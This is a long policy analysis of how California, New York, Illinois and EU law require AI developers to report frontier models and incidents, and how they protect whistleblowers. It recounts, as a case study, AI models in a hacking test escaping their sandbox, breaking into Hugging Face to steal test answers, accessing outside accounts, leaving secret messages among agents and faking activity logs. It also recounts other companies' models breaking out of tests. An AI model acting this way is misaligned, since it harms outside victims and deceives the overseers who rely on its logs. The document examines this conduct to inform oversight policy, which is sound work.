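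On August 10, 2026, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing after OpenAI's models hacked another company during an internal test. The committee had analyzed SB 53 before it passed, but even its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, did not seem to know whether developers were following it. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law had been in force for more than seven months by then, and on the default schedule, a large frontier developer with assessments to report should have filed at least twice.

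Bauer-Kahan's remark was about the whole law and is not evidence that any company had broken it. Anyone can partly check compliance by looking for a framework on a company's website or a transparency report for a new model, but people outside Cal OES and the companies can't easily check whether the summaries were sent. Mission Local quotes Cal OES officials only on whether OpenAI had to file an incident report, and does not mention whether the company had sent a summary about the risks of its internal tests.

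*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie study with Scott Singer as lead writer, says California's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The summaries do not yet fit this description very well, since Cal OES has no express right to see the assessments behind them. The study also treats important choices as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be, which affects the summaries too. If a framework committed a company to particular tests at particular times, Cal OES could work out which assessments to expect and notice when one was missing. Cal OES is at least gaining some expertise, as Michael Chen, one of the study's writers, has since joined the agency.

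*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, because the tests might be obsolete within a year. But the argument is stronger for public documents than for confidential ones. Critics can complain about a weak published framework, and legislators can tighten the law. If a company sends Cal OES an empty summary, only a few officials will see it, and SB 53 does not require them to tell the Legislature. Legislators might have to decide whether to strengthen the reporting duty without knowing whether the summaries contain anything useful.

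## Reports of serious incidents, and the 2026 case that fell outside them

A company can largely choose when to send its internal-use summaries, but it has only days to report a critical safety incident. In California, this duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and covers unreleased models as well as products on sale. A government could therefore learn about an unreleased model from an incident report within about two weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked another company, but a California official later said the event did not meet the threshold for a report.

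### Four kinds of incident

California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
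- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. If foreign spies copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the US government would want to know that day, but the company would not have to file an incident report with California unless the theft led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition that includes weight thefts resulting in property damage or loss, but that definition does not determine what companies must report.

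Similarly, a model could escape onto outside servers and run there for a month without triggering the loss-of-control clause, as long as it injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the government and the public would already know about any disaster large enough to count as catastrophic.

### Deadlines and contents

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. A developer might argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation confirms every part of the definition, which could take weeks. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect in January 2027, and they make it harder to delay the start of that period. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, the 72 hours can begin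 when a company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly adopted only the reasonable-belief test.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to warn an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours. The agency that handles AI reports might therefore not be the first to hear of it.

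The report needs little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to explain what the model can do, compare it with models on the market or attach records. It may amend the report if it learns more, but no state requires this. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to ask follow-up questions.

Regulations from New York's new office may require further information after a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. This would help only if an event met the definition of such an incident, unless the office also used its general power to require additional reports.

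### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a later hearing, cites a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

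Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anyone could download. An official who read the announcement would have learned that an AI system could do this, but not that a leading American developer had built it.

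OpenAI (2026) supplied that information on July 21, writing that the attack involved several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and "an even more capable pre-release model." A week later, the company added that the unreleased model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. It also disclosed that its models had got into four accounts on other online services during the incident.

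KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The statement, as KQED reports it, does not include when OpenAI did so or how much it told them.

Other companies soon made similar disclosures. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, after a mistake in setting up the test environment had left them with a route to the internet. Meta also disclosed a breakout. Reuters later connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these events either.

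Anthropic's disclosure also shows a weakness in any reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic found its three incidents because it searched old records after OpenAI's announcement. If it had never searched, no such deadline would have required it to report them.

On August 10, two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that when the Legislature passed the law, no frontier company had met its incident thresholds.

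### Did the deception clause apply?

The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could have had a duty to report it only under the deception clause. That clause was easy to overlook. The Assembly's background paper describes SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception. Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the clause and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, though they thought each was open to dispute.

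The first question was whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The evidence became stronger in late August. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate the models' behavior but not the company's own failures. According to Mission Local, they found that the models' agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. An agent that falsifies its logs misleads whoever relies on them to monitor it, so this element now looks much easier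 to satisfy than in July.

KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behavior in question is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set problems inside a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not planned for an attack on a real business.

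An earlier test at Anthropic comes closer to fitting the exclusion. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, but it also built a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. Even in this case, a lawyer could argue about whether the exclusion covered the extra steps.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack did. It caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. They accept that better hacking skills make an AI system potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. If greater capability were enough by itself, the requirement would exclude very little.

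There is a reasonable case on the other side. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, though on a much smaller scale than the definition requires. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings." Someone who had thought such an attack very unlikely would have good reason to raise their estimate. Whether the increase is "material" depends partly on how high the estimate was before, and SB 53 doesn't set a baseline.

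So it is still arguable that OpenAI had to file a report. Snow gave his view more than two weeks before the public learned about the faked logs, and it would not bind a court. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue for fines under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack. But if he sued over a missing report, OpenAI could answer that the agency meant to receive the report had not thought one was due.

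Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the clause. To decide whether an incident qualifies, someone must already know whether a model deceived its developer and how much the danger has grown, which is what an incident report is supposed to help officials find out. Under the present rules, the company alone makes the first judgment, and if it decides that the incident doesn't qualify, officials may never see the facts behind that decision.

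### How the prototype came to light

OpenAI's prototype would probably never have appeared in a transparency report, since the company had no plans to release it. At most, a few Cal OES officials might have read about it in a confidential internal-use summary. The public learned that the model existed because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and OpenAI then chose to explain it.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice the intrusion because it is an AI company with automated detection and the skill to reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A less capable victim might have missed it or blamed it on ordinary criminals. KQED notes that California makes hacked companies disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule in force required the developer of an AI system that did the hacking to tell the public.

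Circumstances may also have influenced OpenAI's choice. The company says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But by the time OpenAI published its account, Hugging Face had gone public, hired forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement, so investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. There is no way to know whether OpenAI would have told the public about the prototype if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. The public learned of the May incident from journalists, which gives some reason to doubt that it would have.

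If the incident had qualified and the clock had started on July 13, the last day of the attack, New York's 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report by July 16, when the rest of the world still didn't know whose models were responsible. Officials would have learned of the incident up to five days before OpenAI's own announcement. California's deadline would have been July 28, a week after the announcement, so its law might not have brought them the news any sooner.

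The reporting period could have started much earlier, since Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Irregular activity is not necessarily a critical safety incident, but an official investigating the delay would want to know what the company had seen and when.

Even after OpenAI's announcement, outsiders knew only roughly what the prototype could do. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, so they could not tell which feats depended on the stronger model. According to the Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's paper, Hugging Face's analysis found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that the models found holes in its defenses much faster than any human. This was useful evidence about the speed of automated attacks, but not about whether the prototype could speed up OpenAI's research or whether OpenAI was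 ahead of its rivals.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that were still open when they wrote in July: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how different their safeguards were from those of released models, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and regain control. A report could have met SB 53's requirements without answering any of them.

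They also warn that voluntary reporting puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. After its announcement, OpenAI faced the Attorney General's investigation and demands from members of Congress for key records. That could discourage a rival that had found something similar in its logs from reporting it, although Anthropic and Meta did come forward.

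The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the Legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will cover incidents the agency has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. The report could leave out the best-known AI incident of the law's first year if Cal OES keeps to its view of the threshold.

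### Proposals for a wider rule

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to require a report whenever an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. This is a fair description of the law, and there are good reasons for the limit. AI companies suffer phishing and stolen passwords like everyone else, and an agency that received a report of every case would have trouble finding the important ones. But in July the attackers were the company's own models, including one unknown to the public. Legislators could require reports of such attacks without requiring them for every breach.

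Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, he had an interest in this conclusion. In July, he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that SB 1047 would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Such measures might have prevented the attack, which would have been better than a prompt report of it.

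Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to base the duty to report on what a government would learn. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, if it indicated advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, or if it showed that a company's safety or security measures had failed. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They argue that because a basic report takes little effort, the law can require one for many more events and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. The law could allow a brief notice first and a full account later, to avoid distracting a company during an emergency.

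This approach would help a government follow AI progress much better than the present definition does. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified on all three grounds. Companies might disagree about what counts as "unexpected" or "advanced", but Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the rules as it learns which events matter.

OpenAI made a narrower proposal on August 21. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it as the first request by a major AI lab to change SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

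The Hugging Face attack clearly fits this definition, but a breakout that harmed no outsider might not. On July 20, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the model did not break into anything belonging to GitHub or its users, the proposed definition would probably exclude the escape, even though it also revealed something about the model's abilities. The request, as The Next Web describes it, also focuses on monitoring, and a company can monitor its models closely without telling the state what it finds.

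OpenAI's motives drew some suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had opposed SB 1047 and had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead, though he accepted that they might be necessary. OpenAI said that its stricter safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's earlier lobbying closely, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

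The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act on it in time. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the law did not change.

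## What the European Union requires developers to tell the AI Office

None of the three US state laws requires a company to announce that it is training a particular model, but the European Union's rules come closer. A company that plans to sell a very large model there has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, often before training has finished. Most of the leading developers have also agreed to send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. These reports are much more detailed than anything a US state receives, but lawyers disagree about whether a company has to send one for a model it doesn't release.

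### The Act and the code

The AI Act is binding law and applies even to foreign companies if they put their models on the European market. Its heaviest duties concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a company must notify the Commission of such a model, test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

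Most of the details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. A company that signs the code can use it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it is obeying the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The reports and fixed deadlines described below come from the code unless the Act is named, so a company that hasn't signed might send the AI Office something quite different.

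Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The trade news site PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. It covers serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider other risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security and "risks from concentration of power". These are closer to a decisive capability than anything in the state laws. But after considering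 these additional risks, a signatory may conclude that its model doesn't pose them.

### Notice during training

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that a model will meet it. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, because they plan large training runs and reserve the computing power well ahead.

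However, the notice doesn't reveal much. It must show that the model meets the threshold, and the company may add arguments that the model is nevertheless not among the most capable or poses no systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, so every model that counts as a frontier model in California exceeds it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach it in under 12 days. A company would send the same kind of notice for a routine successor to its current product as for a model that could transform military planning.

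The notices might still help an official who tracked them. If a company gave notice of a large model and then released nothing for a year, the AI Office could ask what had happened to it. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That could help with efficient models, provided someone tells the Commission they exist.

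It is less clear whether a company must give notice of a model it never intends to sell. One passage of the FAQ describes the duty as applying when a company is "developing" a model with systemic risk, but another refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

### From notice to release

| What the company sends | When | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | AI Act |
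| Safety and security framework | Ready within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days | Code |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim report | Code |
| Updated Model Report | When the case for the model's safety weakens; at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Code |

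If a signatory approves a large training run on January 1 and releases the model on October 1, it would have to notify the Commission by January 15. It would need to have a framework in place by February 12 and give it to the AI Office about a week later. The Model Report would be due by October 1, or about three weeks later if the AI Office accepted an interim version. The code requires no scheduled report on that model in the seven months between the framework and the release.

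The framework is more useful than its American counterpart because it must include a forecast. Signatories define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. A forecast that a company would pass its next tier for cyberattacks within six months, for example, would give officials early warning.

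But the company chooses the tiers, as it chooses its thresholds in California, and it might not include a separate tier for the speed of AI research. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and it mentions AI systems that autonomously create or improve other models as a way people could lose control. A signatory would therefore find it hard to ignore the subject, but could treat it as one part of a broader assessment. Signatories have to keep the framework up to date, but the regular review is only once a year, so a forecast could be badly out of date before anyone revised it.

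### What a Model Report contains

A Model Report must give the AI Office all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, whereas a large developer's transparency report under SB 53 summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The company must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of people. It must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An expert at the AI Office could use these samples to check whether a low score reflected a weak model or a badly designed test.

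The report must also include several things that bear directly on a company's lead over its rivals:

- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, supervising or testing other models;
- the methods and resources it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI systems;
- how its future and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave;
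- anything that materially changes the risks, such as a newly found relationship between computing power and performance, or a design that makes training much more efficient.

A government would learn more about AI progress from a truthful and detailed report on these four points than from any document the state laws require. The report could also partly make up for the wait until release, because developers must use the report on each new model to discuss the models that will follow it.

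Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 show how this might work. METR had tested Mythos 5.2 within about three weeks of the system card for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 on the European market the day it published the system card, it owed the AI Office a full or interim Model Report by that day. The full report had to describe how Anthropic's more advanced models might differ from Mythos 5.1. The AI Office may therefore have known something about Mythos 5.2 weeks before the public did.

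How much the AI Office learned would depend on how candid Anthropic was. Under the code, a company only has to give a "high-level description" of future models, and a sentence about expected improvements in coding and research could be enough. Outsiders can't easily check the reports because the AI Office has to keep them confidential. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

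Companies can't redact the version they send to the AI Office unless national security laws require it. This means they can't remove trade secrets, as they can from the documents they publish in California. The national security exception could matter a great deal for American companies. For example, if the US government classified a model's ability to break into military networks, the company might have to leave this out of its report to the AI Office.

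### Serious incidents

The deadline for the first report of a serious incident depends on the kind of harm. It starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights;
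- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The code is stricter here than the state laws, because a company must report the theft of a model even if nobody is hurt. The first report must identify the model and the victims and describe the chain of events. The company must then add information at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a full account within 60 days of resolving it. The full account must analyze the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

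The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI had learned of its models' role on July 13, the last day of the hacking, its first report would have been due on July 18, three days before it told the public. But the attack happened during a test and involved an unreleased prototype, so the company could argue that European law did not apply.

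### A model that never leaves the company

One reading of the Act leaves out internal models, because the Act covers general-purpose models that a company places "on the market" in the EU. Its definition of such models excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(6) exempts models made solely for scientific research. On this reading, a company could train the world's most powerful model and use it for research for two years without having to report it to the AI Office.

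Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the other reading, under which a company's duties could begin when its own staff start using a model. Staff rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to company code, computers and other tools, and the result is what the Act calls an AI system. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying one "for own use in the Union". According to a recital, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should also count as placed on the market.

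On the narrow reading, the AI Office gets a Model Report at release, if at all, while on the broad reading it could get the report when internal use begins. For Mythos 5.2, the broad reading could have given the office more than six weeks of extra warning.

The same recital limits the broad reading by exempting models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others.

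A model that helps run a chatbot for European customers would probably qualify, but one that designs next year's model is harder to classify. The company could argue that its current products work without the research model. The Commission could reply that a company that has to sell a better model every few months can't stay in business without its research.

Pistillo considers the exemption for scientific research narrow, because a company must have developed the model specifically for research and use it for nothing else. To separate science from product development, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study deception would be exempt, but a system that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not.

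Pistillo admits that neither test is clear-cut. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made with no product in mind may end up in the next commercial model. He also reads the exemption for testing as covering only work done before internal use, so it no longer applies once staff start using the system in their work.

I find the broad reading plausible for a research system that European staff use every day.

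The requirement to inform the AI Office is much weaker for a company that keeps its best model out of Europe. The Act covers a company's own use of a system "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that it might also cover an American company that shares a system's output with European staff. If only employees in California used the model and its results, the company would have a strong argument that it didn't have to tell the AI Office anything. An American company that wanted to hide a decisive lead could arrange this fairly easily.

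It is also unclear which duties apply while a company is still developing a model it plans to sell. The Commission had said that the AI Office would clarify this, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the resulting guidelines, found no significant explanation in them. The guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Signatories to the code do accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

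### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026, the Commission depended heavily on developers' cooperation. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reported. Agence Europe also reported that the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

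Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it, when evaluating a model, to ask for the weights and source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were testing.

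No US state agency has comparable powers under the three state laws. With employee-level access, evaluators could measure a model's abilities instead of relying on the company's account. But the Commission has to know that a model exists before it can ask for access, and a company could refuse access to an internal model by arguing that the Act doesn't cover it.

A developer that refused would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own." In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal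 proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation.

Politics might make the Commission more cautious. In July, it fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's hacking incidents gave the Commission its first chance to use these powers. On July 31, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report.

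By early September, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to developers it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects. Virkkunen said in October that the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission convened its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

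On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. By December 6, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not announced a formal case.

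Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU. Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The sources also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption. Some lawyers doubt this because both companies were running tests at the time.

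The Commission may have a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because it was already on sale. The exemption for testing covers only work that a company does before it places a model on the market. If OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU at the time of the attack, the Commission could pursue the company over that model without settling whether the Act covers the unreleased prototype. That might be enough for a fine, but it would not settle whether the AI Office has any right to be told about the next prototype.

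## Legal protection for employees who warn the authorities

An employee could tell the authorities what a company leaves out of its reports, but might lose their job and valuable shares for doing so. Whistleblower laws forbid such retaliation, but most protect only people who report illegal acts, and it isn't illegal to build an extremely capable model and keep it secret.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report to a government agency or a superior, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that what they report breaks a federal, state or local law. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that such protections were of little use to them because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

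In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give the example of a company whose tests show that its new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. They doubted that an employee fired for reporting the results to a government agency would have had any legal remedy.

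SB 53 has since banned misleading statements, so any employee in California could now report the company's false statements as a violation. But if the company had said nothing false, the employee would need a law that protects warnings about danger as well as reports of lawbreaking.

### Who can report a danger under SB 53

SB 53 protects warnings about danger only if they come from a "covered employee". The California Legislature limited this term to staff whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents.

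It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, notes that the provisions count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. On a broad reading, they therefore cover anyone who works on information security, which could be a large share of the staff. On a narrow reading, they cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophes. A court may have to decide. An engineer whose job is to make models better at research would have a weak claim on either reading.

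A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee doesn't have to be right, but the danger has to reach the law's high threshold for deaths, injuries or damage in a single incident. A model that might cause hundreds of deaths in separate accidents may not qualify. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't estimate the harm from a new technology that precisely.

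The definition also depends on the kind of danger. LawAI points out that it excludes a cyberattack or theft that a human directs the model to commit, whatever the scale. A model that let a small team of human hackers break into most of a country's military networks might therefore fall outside the definition, although few capabilities would interest a government more. Danger to national security does not qualify by itself either.

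The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 cover more models than the rest of the law. They apply to any general-purpose model made by a frontier developer, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A covered employee could therefore warn about a small, efficient model for which the company owed the state no reports.

Employees who aren't covered can still use the general law to report violations of SB 53. They could tell an agency that the company had hidden a critical safety incident, published a misleading account of its risks, or skipped an assessment it had promised in its framework. Each new legal duty on developers therefore adds to what employees can safely report. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose the pace of their research, so concealing it isn't a violation that employees can report.

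### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns California's Attorney General, "a federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee doesn't have to warn the company first.

The federal option is important because developers' own reports under SB 53 go to a state office, while an employee can take a warning directly to a federal authority. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress. The term does not include journalists or campaign groups, even in an emergency.

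Cal OES is also missing from the list, although it receives the companies' reports on the same subjects. The general law protects an employee who reports a violation to Cal OES, but not one who warns it about a danger that breaks no law.

The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the federal government, the Governor, the Legislature or another state agency after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, but doesn't have to. LawAI says that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established its authority over the risks employees report. The law exempts the reports from public records requests but doesn't guarantee that outside recipients will keep the employee's name confidential.

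A large frontier developer must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously within the company. It must give the person who complained monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also report complaints and its responses to its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the complaint. The board could learn through this process about something managers had kept from it, but the government would not.

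The anonymity may offer little protection, because a company can often guess who wrote a complaint when only a few people could have known the facts. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the employee. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel as intended, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 for retaliation.

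### If the company retaliates

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. In court, the employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. These rules help employees a great deal, because companies rarely record that they are firing someone for talking to the government.

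An employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, for example to get their job back. When deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

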